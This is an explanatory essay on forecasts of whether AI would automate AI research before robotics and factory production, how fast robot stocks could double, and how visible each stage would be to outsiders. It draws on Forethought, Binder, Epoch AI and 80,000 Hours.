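# The order in which AI would automate AI research, robotics and factory work, and whether outsiders could see it happen

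## What the order of automation means, and who counts as an outsider

Researchers and engineers design artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and a much larger number of people mine the metals, make the chips, build the data centres and run the power plants that those systems depend on. Many forecasters expect AI to take over most of this work eventually. They disagree about which part it would take over first, how soon the rest would follow, and whether anyone outside the AI companies would notice at the time.

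The most common forecast is that AI will automate AI research first, then robotics, then AI production. AI research covers all the work of improving AI systems: engineering, running experiments and choosing what to try next. A typical task is finding out why a training run (the long computation that produces a new model) stopped improving overnight and deciding whether to restart it. Robotics covers machines that move around and handle things, along with the software that controls them. One robotics problem is picking a single part out of a jumbled bin, which factories still mostly leave to people. AI production is the physical chain that makes and runs AI, from mines and chip factories to data centres and power plants. Its tasks include an ironworker's job of catching a steel beam as it hangs from the crane, lining it up and bolting it in place.

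These stages can overlap within a single workplace. *The AI industrial explosion, part 5*, a post on the forum LessWrong, breaks down heavy-industry jobs and classes only 33% of the tasks as needing movement and manual dexterity. More than half would not need a robot, because they either disappear once the human workers leave or consist of paperwork, data collection and coordination that a remote worker could handle. The rest involve operating machines such as cranes (6%) and reading instruments or judging things by eye (8%). The categories are rough, but they suggest that AI could take over a good part of a power plant's work before any robots arrived.

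### Good's argument and the two explosions

Forecasters care about the order because of an argument about feedback. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers treats Good's passage as the basic statement of the idea.

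Good's machine is better than people at everything intellectual, so the question of order hardly comes up. In an earlier version, from Good's *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), people hand over "all the problems of science and technology" at once and no longer need to work. Present-day forecasters think a less general system could start an intelligence explosion, by which they mean rapid, self-reinforcing growth in AI capability once AI does the work of improving AI. In *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours describes how a system that was excellent at AI research but mediocre at most other jobs could start one. AI research could therefore be automated before other work.

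The industrial explosion, the physical counterpart, is rapid, self-reinforcing growth in output once robots and factories can build more robots and factories. Nothing like it happens today because nobody can manufacture workers. An owner who doubles the machines in a factory but keeps the same staff gets much less than double the output. If robots can do the staff's work and also build robots, the owner can double both, and the larger stock of machines can then build even more. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, place a "technology explosion" between the intelligence and industrial explosions, a burst of discovery across the sciences that would improve the robots. They also expect industrial growth to allow more AI by supplying more chips and electricity. The order of the stages therefore depends partly on which one is treated as the start.

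### Starting, finishing and the gap between

"AI research comes first" can mean that its automation starts first, finishes first, or leads by a particular length of time. People often argue about the claim while meaning different things by it.

On a loose reading of "starts", automation started first in factory work, decades ago. Industrial robot arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, and some plants run with nobody inside. But engineers have to plan each arm's motions in advance, which often costs several times as much as the arm itself, so the arms mostly repeat one task. Forecasters who expect factory work to be automated last are thinking of machines that can work out how to do a job themselves.

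Finishing is a harder standard, because a stage can begin early and then stall on a few tasks that are hard to automate. Where to draw the finishing line is also a choice. The researcher Ajeya Cotra uses three thresholds, from AI that can just manage without people to AI that does better without them. Even an unfinished stage can change a great deal. Binder (2026) calculates in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that if people must still do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 can move to it, and production can grow 20-fold before it needs more workers. This assumes that the freed workers can do the remaining task, which is probably true if the task is carrying boxes but seems much less certain if it is repairing the machines that print circuits onto chips.

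The length of the gap depends on what one measures. Binder argues that the gap in ability could be close to nothing, because an AI that could do every remote job, including mechanical engineering and animation, would already need spatial reasoning, physical prediction and real-time control, which are most of what it takes to operate a robot. But the robots would still have to be built. In Binder's model of the build-out, electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again, so the gap is several years if one measures the build-out instead.

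80,000 Hours finds two main camps among people who expect large effects from AI. The faster camp expects an intelligence explosion lasting three to 12 months, followed by an accelerating industrial explosion. The slower camp expects research, technology and industry to speed up together over five to 20 years, with almost no gap between research and industry. Forethought, an Oxford research institute, has made the fullest case that AI would automate factory work after research.

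### Two senses of "gradual"

The word "gradual" causes similar trouble because it can mean either slow or continuous, and a process can easily be one and not the other. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* illustrates this with Mount Everest, where each point on the face is hardly higher than the point a millimetre away, yet the mountain is dangerously steep. The post discusses a forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI goes, without any jumps, from doing 20% of human jobs (weighted by economic value) to doing all of them in about three years, and becomes significantly superhuman within a year after that.

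Even a "slow" AI takeoff, by one widely used definition, would bring the fastest economic growth in history by a wide margin. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, whom MacAskill and Moorhouse quote, calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year. At 3% a year, doubling takes about 23 years.

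A continuous takeoff may even arrive sooner than a sudden one. *Slow takeoff is a terrible term for maybe even faster*, another LessWrong post, argues that smooth progress means each generation of AI helps to produce the next throughout, whereas a sudden jump tends to mean that nobody seriously applied AI to AI development until near the end. With a continuous but faster takeoff, outsiders would have intermediate steps to notice but less time to act on them.

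### Moravec's paradox

Much of the intuition that AI would automate research before robotics goes back to Moravec's paradox, the idea that tasks people find easy, such as handling objects, are often hard for machines, and vice versa. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in 1988 that computers reach adult level at checkers or intelligence tests fairly easily but struggle to match a one-year-old at seeing and moving about.

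Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Our ancestors competed at perception and movement for hundreds of millions of years, while longhand arithmetic is recent. According to Moravec's *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000), tens of billions of neurons can barely process one digit per second when we do it. Moravec's earlier *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) compares human abilities to a landscape being flooded by rising computing power, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and hand-eye coordination on the peaks.

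In *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, Ege Erdil (2024) gave the argument more structure. The human genome is far too small to list the strengths of the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections, so evolution cannot have written skills into the brain directly. It could instead shape the brain's layout and way of learning. It had the most time to do this for skills that are both old and valuable for survival, most clearly perception and movement. Abstract reasoning is too new to have been refined this way, so AI developers can match people at it with cruder methods if they have enough data. Erdil also proposes a rough test: the wider the gap between the median person and the best at a task, given equal training, the earlier AI should automate it. By this test, software engineering and the abstract parts of research, including AI research, should be among the first work automated, and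 the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons should come later. Erdil calls this account speculative.

Schaal's *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) scores 19,000 tasks from a database of American occupations. It ranks management, science and engineering as the most exposed to automation, and maintenance, agriculture and construction as the least. Schaal built the scoring on Moravec's paradox, with measures such as the spread in human performance and the supply of data, so the ranking shows what the paradox implies for the labour market but is not evidence that the paradox is true.

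The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that there is any such evidence. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), on AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan points out that nobody has tested the paradox on a fair sample of tasks. Many tasks are easy for both people and machines (measuring the brightness of an image, playing tic-tac-toe) or hard for both (reading undeciphered scripts, picking hit songs), but AI researchers find these uninteresting. If they are left out, the remaining tasks will show a paradox whether or not it holds for tasks in general. Computer vision was a standard example of a task easy for people and hard for machines until deep learning produced a breakthrough around 2012. Narayanan warns that robotics could have a similar breakthrough, and that the paradox gives false comfort about this possibility.

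Narayanan is equally doubtful about the other half, the idea that reasoning is easy for machines. Narayanan argues that AI reasons well in closed domains with fixed rules and quick feedback, such as chess, but much less well in open ones, such as law. The essay dates from January 2026, and by August Binder could cite original AI proofs on long-standing open problems in mathematics. That is a big advance, but in a field where a proof can be checked line by line. Some parts of AI research also give quick feedback, such as whether code runs or a test score improves, but it takes longer to find out whether an idea deserved a month of computing time.

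Moravec's paradox gives a reason to expect AI to *start* automating research before it starts on plumbing. It is weak evidence about which it will finish first, since the last tasks in research may be the open-ended ones, and it doesn't indicate how much time would separate the two. Part of Moravec's map of human abilities is also doubtful. It places social interaction among the hardest for AI, alongside hand-eye coordination, yet fluent chatbots arrived well before capable household robots.

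### Who is watching, and what they can see

In these forecasts, an outsider is anyone without privileged access to an AI company. The public sees products, prices and whatever the company announces. A rival company sees the same things but can interpret them better, because it runs similar experiments and knows what its own models can do. A government can demand records or count chips and power connections where the law allows, though most officials have no more information than a newspaper reader. Evaluators with access are outsiders only in that the company doesn't employ them. They can study its non-public data and interview its staff, usually for as long as the company agrees.

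These observers may also see only part of what is happening. If a company releases a model far better than its last, everyone can see the improvement, but its cause is harder to determine. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that computing power in the largest training runs grows about 4.5 times a year, that better algorithms add a gain of about three times, and that improvements after initial training add another three. Together, these multiply to a roughly 40-fold effective increase each year. If AI researchers inside the company doubled the algorithmic factor, the total would rise to about 80, but doubling the growth in the company's computing power would have the same effect. An outsider could not tell from the finished model alone which had happened.

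Seeing automation happen can also mean seeing it in time to act. Binder recounts that in 2026 the US government placed temporary export controls on Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, days after its release. Officials were responding to a public product. With an internal model, which a company uses itself and has not released, they have nothing to respond to unless the company volunteers the information or the law requires disclosure. The internal gap is the time between a capability first existing inside a company and the public learning of it.

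Robots and factories are harder to hide than automated research. They need land, planning permission and power lines, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect an industrial explosion to transform the world visibly. Even so, outsiders could not tell from seeing a new robot plant whether AI designed it. Research could be automated without visibly changing daily life. In the faster scenario that 80,000 Hours describes, ten million digital researchers work in a data centre while people's lives carry on as normal, and less than a year later there are 300 million, smarter than people. If research is automated first, the earliest warning would come from the stage that is hardest to observe.

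A year gives institutions little time to respond. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that during the COVID-19 pandemic, American regulators held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the rules required 15 days' public notice. A slower, more visible process would leave far more room for such delays. But 80,000 Hours warns that the final acceleration might then begin in a world with more intense conflict and more robots already in place.

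The order also affects who ends up with power. 80,000 Hours estimates that if research is automated first, a single company could have ten or 100 times the intellectual capacity of today's entire scientific community before many people had lost their jobs. Once production is automated, the advantage goes to whoever controls the machines. Binder calculates that in an economy that doubles every year, a two-year lead means four times the output. Binder also fears that governments would feel less need to answer to their citizens if they no longer needed them as taxpayers or soldiers. The length of the gap between these two stages matters a good deal, because until production is automated, even a company with the best researchers in the world depends on other people's mines, factories and power plants, and those people can refuse to supply it.

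## Forethought's case that factories follow research

How long those people could keep refusing depends on how quickly robots could replace them, which Davidson and Hadshar (2025) tried to work out for Forethought in *The Industrial Explosion*. They argue that the industrial explosion will start after the intelligence explosion has started and move more slowly at first, though it could become extremely fast. They call the paper a rough research note, published to get feedback, and warn that they are less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions.

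Davidson and Hadshar's claim is about which explosion starts first, so the two could still overlap for years. They also give no dates. The horizontal axis of the main chart is marked only "Time", and a commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *The Industrial Explosion* asked for years to go with it. They estimate how fast robots could multiply once AI can control a robot as well as people control their own bodies, but not how long it would take to reach that point. That wait could be a large part of the gap between automated research and automated production.

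### Why research would come first

Davidson and Hadshar give three reasons to expect AI to automate cognitive work before physical work. First, cognitive tasks are less varied, especially in key fields such as AI research. Second, they produce more data, because people write documents and meeting notes as they work and companies could record their screens, whereas collecting data on physical work is expensive. Third, they are entirely virtual, so AI avoids the practical difficulties of acting in the physical world. For example, an AI that writes faulty code can try again in seconds, but a robot that drops a gearbox may break it.

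These arguments don't rely on Moravec's evolutionary explanation, so they would hold even if Narayanan is right that nobody has properly tested the paradox. The point about narrowness applies best to AI research. It also reduces the conflict with Binder's argument that an AI able to do every remote job could already operate a robot, because AI could master AI research well before it could do every remote job. The point about data is less convincing because, although code and experiment logs are plentiful, few documents record how a good researcher decides what to try next.

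Factory work might also be automated later because it needs more computation. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adapts a model of economic growth by assuming that replacing an hour of physical work takes orders of magnitude more computation than replacing an hour of cognitive work, since a robot has to perceive and correct its movements in real time. In the paper's numerical example, workers keep about half of all income for a long period after AI has automated cognitive work, but lose that half too by year 100. The order of automation follows from the assumption about computation, so the model can't be evidence for that order.

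Davidson and Hadshar give two reasons why the physical feedback loop would also run more slowly. The first is that robots improve more slowly than AI. They estimate that the computing power a dollar buys in AI chips doubles about every two years, and that algorithms double in efficiency every year or less. They guess that the doubling time for robots is one to four years. Goldman Sachs reported that robot costs had recently fallen by 40% a year, which would halve them in 1.4 years, but it had earlier forecast declines of only 15–20% a year, which would halve them in three to four years.

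A commenter on *The Industrial Explosion* noted that the chip data since 2008 look more like a doubling every four to five years than every two, and one of the two authors agreed. Gains from chips and algorithms multiply, so if chips double every two years and algorithms every year, the AI work that a dollar buys doubles every eight months. If chips take four and a half years instead, it doubles about every ten months, which is still much faster than the 1.4 years for robots.

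The other reason, the longer lag in copying and building, seems stronger. A company can run millions of copies of a powerful AI as soon as it has trained one, but it would need years to manufacture millions of humanoid robots, even with a perfect design. A complex factory also takes longer to build than an AI takes to train. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, written for the research organisation Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) suppose that demand for robots surges at the end of 2027 because robots can suddenly do most manual work. They think factories could clearly be making 1.5–3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5–10 million. Building new factories takes time, and so does expanding the supply of precision reducers, the gear units that let a small motor lift a heavy limb. Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary human managers run everything and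 that robots don't help, so an AI-run build-out could go faster, though still far more slowly than copying an AI.

The lag would be much shorter where the machines already exist. Another LessWrong commenter noted that Tesla's fleet is limited by its AI rather than by the number of cars. If human-level AI arrived tomorrow, it could start driving those cars and flying the world's drones without anyone building a factory.

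### From directed workers to self-copying factories

Davidson and Hadshar divide the industrial explosion into three stages: human labour directed by AI, autonomous robot factories, and nanotechnology.

In the stage of directed labour, people still do the physical work but AI tells them how. A worker might wear a phone with a camera and microphone so that AI could watch each task and give immediate advice. AI could also use the recordings to redesign a factory's methods, or track everyone on a large building project and adjust the plan as they worked. Because this requires only better cognition, Davidson and Hadshar expect it to come before robot factories. They picture large numbers of people doing manual work because nobody needs their cognitive work any more, and they acknowledge that raising output this way might reduce workers' freedom.

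People can only work so efficiently, so further growth would need robots. Davidson and Hadshar expect robots to take over gradually, with people keeping the tasks where they have the strongest comparative advantage until robots are better than the best manual workers at everything. At that point machines can make more machines without human help. Davidson and Hadshar use "self-replicating robot" to mean a set of factories that can collectively reproduce everything in the set, with some making parts for the machines in others, rather than a single machine that copies itself. Many of the first robots might be humanoid because existing equipment fits human bodies, but later factories could be designed without that constraint.

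Nanotechnology here means machines that build things on the scale of atoms. Davidson and Hadshar reason that small things are quicker to make. Bacteria can double in hours, partly because a small object has more surface for its volume and can take in material faster. Bacteria may be too simple to rebuild an economy, so they look at animals with brains to estimate a top speed. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rats in about six weeks, which suggests doubling times of days or weeks.

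*The Industrial Explosion* originally called biological growth rates an upper bound on how fast industry could grow. One of its authors withdrew the term after a commenter objected that evolution need not have found the fastest possible design. Another commenter argued that the comparison was too generous, because most organisms grow quickly by taking in ready-made compounds, which takes perhaps 1 megajoule per kilogram, whereas industry has to extract its materials from rock, which takes around 100. The author replied that duckweed, a floating plant, makes its own food from sunlight and still doubles within days.

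In Forethought's January 2026 podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill kept the three stages but renamed the last one "atomically precise manufacturing". That stage is by far the most speculative, and because it comes last, it has little bearing on whether factories follow research unless AI skips the robot stage. In the LessWrong discussion, an author granted some chance that AI would do so and go straight to nanotechnology or small-scale biotechnology, in which case outsiders would see no boom in robot factories.

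### The tenfold gain from directing people

Davidson and Hadshar estimate that having AI direct people's work could raise physical output about tenfold over some years, before people reach their limits. They multiply a factor of 2 from more productive workers, 3 from better-run organisations and 2 from additional manual workers to get 12, which they round to 10.

The figure for workers comes from studies of how much output varies between people in the same firm. In a study of mostly manual jobs, a worker one standard deviation above the mean produced 1.2 times the average. If productivity follows a bell curve, a worker three standard deviations above the mean, roughly the best in 700, would produce 1.6 times the average. A similar study implies 1.9 times. To double output, AI would have to make the average labourer about as good as the best of several hundred. One author later conceded on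 LessWrong that instruction alone might not achieve this, and a commenter argued that micromanaging people can't give them physical skill, because that takes muscle memory. But the gain could be larger if the best workers are further ahead than a bell curve implies.

The figure for organisations looks weaker. It draws on papers in which a firm two standard deviations above the mean is 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive as the average. Part 3 of Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) uses similar data, in which a typical American plant at the 90th percentile gets about 50% more output than the average plant from the same inputs. Only about a third of the spread between plants comes from things AI could plausibly supply, such as good management and educated workers. The rest reflects pricing, location and measurement error. A third of 50% is about 17%, which would make the gain closer to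 1.2 times than 3 times. Davidson and Hadshar look further up the distribution, but that explains only part of the difference. If the best plants are more productive partly because of their workers, multiplying the two gains also counts some of the improvement twice.

Davidson and Hadshar cite no evidence for their claim that people moving from cognitive to manual jobs "could easily" double output. A commenter on *The Industrial Explosion* doubted it, because manual workers already far outnumber knowledge workers worldwide and many knowledge workers might prefer to live on benefits. The new workers would also need machines to work with. Steel mills and chemical plants already run around the clock, so they have no empty night shift to fill.

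With more cautious guesses of 1.5 for workers, 1.2 for organisations and 1.5 for additional labour, output would rise 2.7-fold. That is well short of tenfold, but an economy growing at 3% a year would need more than 30 years to grow that much. Poorer countries might gain more. A commenter suggested that a company could hire low-skilled workers in India and make them highly productive by using AI to train and direct them. One author agreed that the estimate suits the United States better and might be too low elsewhere.

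### How long the first robot doubling would take

Davidson and Hadshar measure the growth of autonomous factories by the robot doubling time, the time it takes the stock of robots and other automated machinery to double. The world's most recent doubling took six years. To estimate how fast robots could double if they built one another, Davidson and Hadshar assume today's physical technology and a cheap, abundant supply of AI to control it.

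One of their two methods compares what factories produce with what they are worth. If a factory worth $1 billion adds $1 billion of value a year, and all of that value takes the form of new factories, it can pay for a copy of itself in a year. In 2022, American manufacturing added about $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of physical capital. (The paper prints billions, which leaves the ratio unchanged.)

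Doubling time ≈ capital ÷ value added per year = 5.4 ÷ 2.6 ≈ 2.1 years

Strictly speaking, this is a payback time. If each new machine immediately started producing more machines, compounding would shorten the doubling time to about 1.4 years, before allowing for wear.

Davidson and Hadshar adjust their two-year doubling time in several ways. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, and the calculation ignores the cost of human labour, which is very roughly half of the total. They expect the gain from running factories day and night to outweigh the labour cost. They then assume that superhuman management would shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four, to a year or less. Without this assumption, it would stay near two years. The assumed gain is a scaled-down version of the gains from better workers and better-run organisations in the tenfold estimate, so the doubts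 about those apply here too.

In the other method, Davidson and Hadshar estimate how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for its own construction. They suppose that robots able to do any manual job suddenly appear tomorrow. A manual labourer in the US earns about $40,000 a year. A robot could work day and night, which would triple that figure, and AI direction would make it twice as productive as the average worker.

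$40,000 × 3 × 2 = $240,000 a year

At a price of $100,000, each robot could pay for another in five months. MacAskill and Moorhouse use the same price and get six months. Davidson and Hadshar give prices from $30,000 to $150,000, which would mean anything from about six weeks to seven and a half months. The calculation assumes that robots keep earning today's wages however many there are, but a large supply of robot labour would presumably push wages down.

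Davidson and Hadshar themselves think five months is too short a doubling time. Each robot's $100,000 price covers only a small part of the factory's cost, because the owner spreads that cost over perhaps ten years of production. Doubling the number of robots in one year would require building and paying for a second set of factories within that year, which would raise the factory cost per robot tenfold. With a two-year doubling, the factory cost per robot would rise fivefold, but each robot would by then have earned $480,000, nearly five times its price, which would roughly cover the cost. Building faster is also more expensive. A new factory usually takes one to two years, and doubling in five months would mean building factories in weeks. Both problems shrink at a doubling time of around two years, so Davidson and Hadshar lengthen their estimate to one to two years.

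Forethought then shortens its estimate of the doubling time again. Part of a robot's cost comes from paying engineers, managers and others for cognitive work that AI would do almost for free. If that part is half, the doubling time falls by half, to about a year or less. The half is a guess, though, and a smaller wage bill doesn't make construction faster. Denain and Rivière find that build times also depend heavily on the country. An urgent project in China takes six to nine months and a new plant in most Western countries takes two years or more, although an American company can convert an existing car plant in six to ten months. A one-year doubling therefore seems possible in China, but hard to keep up in the West once there are no more car plants to convert.

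Davidson and Hadshar trust the factory method more than the humanoid one. Their conclusion is not quite consistent, since they put the first doubling on the order of a year in the main text but "on the order of a few years" at the end of the appendix.

Part 1 of Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives a more careful version of the factory method. It uses US data on what each industry buys from the others to include the mines, steel mills and power plants that must also be reproduced to supply a robot factory. It estimates that the economy would double in 1.1 years if labour cost nothing and equipment ran as much as it does now. Including the cost of robots and computing raises this to 1.2 years, or 2.1 years if both cost ten times as much as expected. Binder gets 1.2 years when plants run around the clock and the estimate allows for costlier mining and fuel and for construction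 delays.

These figures assume that people put all output back into growth. Today they reinvest about 20%, and one of Forethought's authors acknowledged on LessWrong that if this continued, robots would double five times more slowly. Binder expects countries and companies to reinvest most of their output to keep up with their rivals, and calculates that an economy reinvesting half would double every 20 months. A doubling time of about a year therefore applies to an economy that has already reorganised around growth. According to part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, American output of machinery and metals could double within months, because the country makes so little of either compared with what rapid growth would need, but electricity supply would limit everything else.

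Davidson and Hadshar thank Binder and a colleague for suggesting the factory method, and Binder thanks Davidson for comments, so Binder's result is not independent confirmation. Denain and Rivière provide a better check. They measured how much production sped up in past emergencies, such as American tank-building in the Second World War, and applied the same acceleration to robots. At that rate, yearly production of established types, such as robotic arms and drones, would double every 10 to 16 months, even without robots building robots. A one-year doubling therefore looks achievable for the robots themselves, though not necessarily for the mines and power plants their production depends on.

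### How the doublings could speed up

A constant doubling time already means exponential growth, without any new technology. This may be partly why Davidson and MacAskill, on Forethought's podcast, consider the case for recursive self-improvement stronger for physical industry than for software. Davidson and Hadshar also expect the doubling time to shrink. If robots become half as expensive to make, the same output buys twice as many, so the stock doubles in half the time.

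How quickly costs would fall depends on the experience curve, which relates a product's cost to how much of it people have made. Davidson and Hadshar found no reliable curve for robots, so they collected figures from elsewhere.

| Sector | Doublings of production needed to halve the cost |
|---|---|
| Chemicals | 1–10 |
| Hardware | 1–2.5 |
| Energy | 2–10 |
| Other industries, mostly electrical | 2–5 |
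| Agriculture | 2–10 |
| Whole economy | 3 |
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 |
| Robots (ARK Invest, without raw data) | 1 |

From these they guess that robots would double between one and five times before the growth rate doubled. The evidence is loose. The agricultural figures, for example, track research spending instead of units produced. A commenter on *The Industrial Explosion* also questioned the number for chips, which implies that costs fall 97% with each doubling of production, when the usual estimate is 20–30%. Davidson and Hadshar's range doesn't depend on the chip figure, which they treat as an outlier.

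To illustrate this kind of acceleration, suppose the doubling time starts at T and halves after every k doublings of the stock. The first k doublings take kT, the next k take half as long, and so on.

kT + kT/2 + kT/4 + … = 2kT

With T at one year and k at 3, the robot stock is eight times its original size after three years, 64 times after four and a half, and 512 times after five and a quarter. The formula gives an infinite number of robots at six years, so some limit has to slow growth before then. Outsiders would see three years of yearly doubling, which would be alarming but possible to follow, and then have less than three years to follow the faster growth after that.

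The total is very sensitive to both T and k. It is two years if k is 1, and 20 years if T is two years and k is 5. Davidson and Hadshar's estimates don't rule out either total.

The illustration ignores materials, land and regulation. Davidson and Hadshar point out that material shortages have never capped economic growth, because people found substitutes or new deposits. A sceptic in the LessWrong discussion replied that a mine normally takes more than a decade to get from exploration to a feasibility decision, then 1.8 years for planning and permits and 2.6 years for construction. One of the authors answered that robots could still double every year if mines took three years to build, because builders could start eight times as many mines at once and have them ready when they were needed. This seems right about construction, but somebody would have to find the ore first, and landowners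 and the planning authority would have to agree.

Energy may limit growth more than ore quality does. In Binder's model, poorer copper and nickel ores barely affect growth, but switching from fossil fuels to solar panels and batteries lengthens the doubling time from about 11 months to 18. Today's solar panels take one to four years to generate the energy used to make them, so a factory that relied on them for the energy to copy itself could hardly double faster than that.

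Davidson and Hadshar calculate that 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could power 100 trillion humanoid robots, about a billion times as many as people had made by 2025. Reaching that number would take 30 doublings. If the acceleration continued throughout, with T at one year and k at 3, the doubling time would by then be under nine hours. On their most aggressive assumption it would be less than a second, which is not believable for anything assembled from parts. One of the two accepted on LessWrong that experience curves probably flatten as a technology nears its limits, until research opens up a new approach.

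### More output before good robots

The stage of directed labour complicates the idea that factories follow research. If AI can raise output by telling people what to do, factories could produce much more while robots are still too clumsy to replace anyone. AI would then transform production before it transformed robotics, the reverse of the usual forecast, but production would not be *automated* because people would still do the physical work. Binder expects something similar for a different reason. Once investors started bidding for machinery and building work, making physical goods would pay better, and factories might hire more people while the boom lasted.

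AI could start directing warehouse workers before it automates AI research. That takes a model that can follow video, understand the process and explain what to do next, and human researchers could build one. The argument from narrowness, data and friction therefore supports only the conclusion that AI would automate AI research before it could run a factory without people.

Outsiders would have a good chance of noticing directed labour. Output per worker would climb while robot sales stayed flat, and the workers would know they were wearing cameras. But these signs, like a new robot plant, would not show whether AI had automated research, since a company that relied on human researchers could sell the same headsets.

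Robots might also run all production in one region while people in the next still work under AI direction. A commenter on *The Industrial Explosion* suggested that a government could avoid converting old factories by setting aside a zone where AI builds a complete automated supply chain from scratch.

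## Which feedback loops can sustain acceleration: software, chips and factories

Even if AI automates research years before factory work, research might not keep accelerating throughout that time. Progress could jump when AI takes over research and then slow down because improvements become harder to find or the AI researchers run short of chips. How far research could get ahead of factory work depends largely on whether better software alone can sustain the acceleration.

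Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) divides AI development into three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI improves training algorithms, training data and the techniques for getting more out of a finished model. In the chip technology loop, AI takes over research at companies that design AI chips (such as NVIDIA), manufacture them (TSMC) or make the machines that print their circuits (ASML). The same number of factories can then produce better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots mine the raw materials, build the factories and make more chips.

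Each loop has a delay before its work produces better AI. Training a new leading model takes about three months, although companies can improve an existing model within days. Better chip technology takes many months to have an effect, because manufacturers must add it to their factories and then make enough chips to matter. Building a new chip factory takes years.

Forethought expects AI to automate the loops in the same order, for much the same reasons Davidson and Hadshar give for factories following research. Chips are also harder to automate because much of the expertise passes from master to apprentice at other firms, where AI companies can't easily collect data on it.

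Forethought describes three possible explosions because the earlier loops would keep running as later ones joined. In the table, "effective compute" means computing power adjusted for how efficiently the software uses it.

| Explosion | Loops involved | Slowest delay | Odds that progress accelerates | Possible growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Software | Training a model (months) | About 50% | 10^12-fold |
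| AI-technology | Software and chip technology | Printing new chips (many months) | About 75% | 10^18-fold |
| Full-stack | All three | Building chip factories (years) | About 90% | 10^23-fold, using energy captured on Earth |

If software alone can sustain acceleration, adding the chip and factory loops shouldn't stop it. Forethought's odds therefore imply a 50% chance that software is enough, a 25% chance that better chips are also needed, a 15% chance that automated factories are needed as well, and a 10% chance that acceleration isn't sustained even with all three. Forethought calls these numbers very rough, and they leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war.

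The estimates of the growth limits are even rougher. For software, Forethought guesses that the first AI to match top human experts will need 100,000 times as much computation to train as a person needs to learn, and that software could close that gap and then become ten million times more efficient than the brain. It equates the combined trillionfold gain with about four jumps the size of the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3, two early OpenAI language models.

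### Who would have to be involved

A company that already had enough chips could attempt a software explosion alone. Forethought thinks this would most likely happen in the United States, which has most of the world's AI chips and leading AI companies. Only the company's leaders and the technical staff whose work AI was taking over would have to know. If the company rented its chips, the data centre's owner could see that the chips were busy but not necessarily what they were running.

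An AI-technology explosion would depend on chip companies and their suppliers in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands as well as the US. TSMC could make a chip without knowing AI had designed it, but nobody could automate TSMC's own research without its managers and many of its engineers finding out. Rival AI companies buy from the same suppliers, so they would probably notice if chips started improving unusually fast.

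A full-stack explosion would also involve miners, builders and electricity companies, so far too many people would know about it for a company to keep it secret. Forethought expects China and the Gulf states to have a larger role here, because they can expand industry quickly and regulate it less. Power would be spread more widely than in the other two explosions.

### When software can speed up its own improvement

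A simple model shows what the software loop needs to sustain acceleration. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, and let X be the total research effort put into it so far. Then r is the number of times A doubles for each doubling of X.

A = X^r

Suppose AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. Software that is twice as efficient then lets the same chips do twice as much research, so in suitable units:

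dX/dt = A

Each doubling of A takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the previous doubling, because improvements get harder to find. But twice as much AI labour is now doing the research, so the time it takes changes by a factor of:

2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is 2, each doubling takes about 0.71 times as long as the last, so progress accelerates. If r is 0.5, each takes twice as long, so progress slows down even though AI is doing all the work. If r is 1, the doubling time stays the same. The table shows how long software would take to become about 1,000 times more efficient (ten doublings) if the first doubling took four months.

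| r | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.83 | About 6,000 years |
| 0.5 | 2 | 341 years |
| 1 | 1 | 3 years 4 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 2 years 1 month |
| 2 | 0.71 | 13 months |
| 3.6 | 0.61 | 10 months |

Forethought cites a 2025 estimate by Davidson and Thomas Houlden that puts r at 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Epoch AI's estimates for several areas of AI run from 0.8 to 3.5. Davidson and Houlden's best guess is only just above the threshold, and their range is consistent with both a software explosion and a near standstill.

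The formula also assumes no penalty for parallel work, so a thousand researchers get as much done in a day as one does in a thousand days. In practice, the thousand researchers would duplicate some of each other's work, so progress would be slower.

Training time is another limit. If r is 2, the tenth doubling would take about five days, far less than the three months it takes to train a new model. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) adds such a delay to a model of the loop and defines a reproduction number, similar to the one epidemiologists use for a virus. The number compares how much an improvement helps later research with how much harder further progress has become. When it is above 1, a small gain leads to larger gains later.

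Each development cycle can multiply an extra gain by at most the reproduction number, however fast the research is. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a three-month cycle, the gain would take at least five months to double. AI could exceed this rate for a while by improving existing models, or for longer if it found ways to train new ones more quickly.

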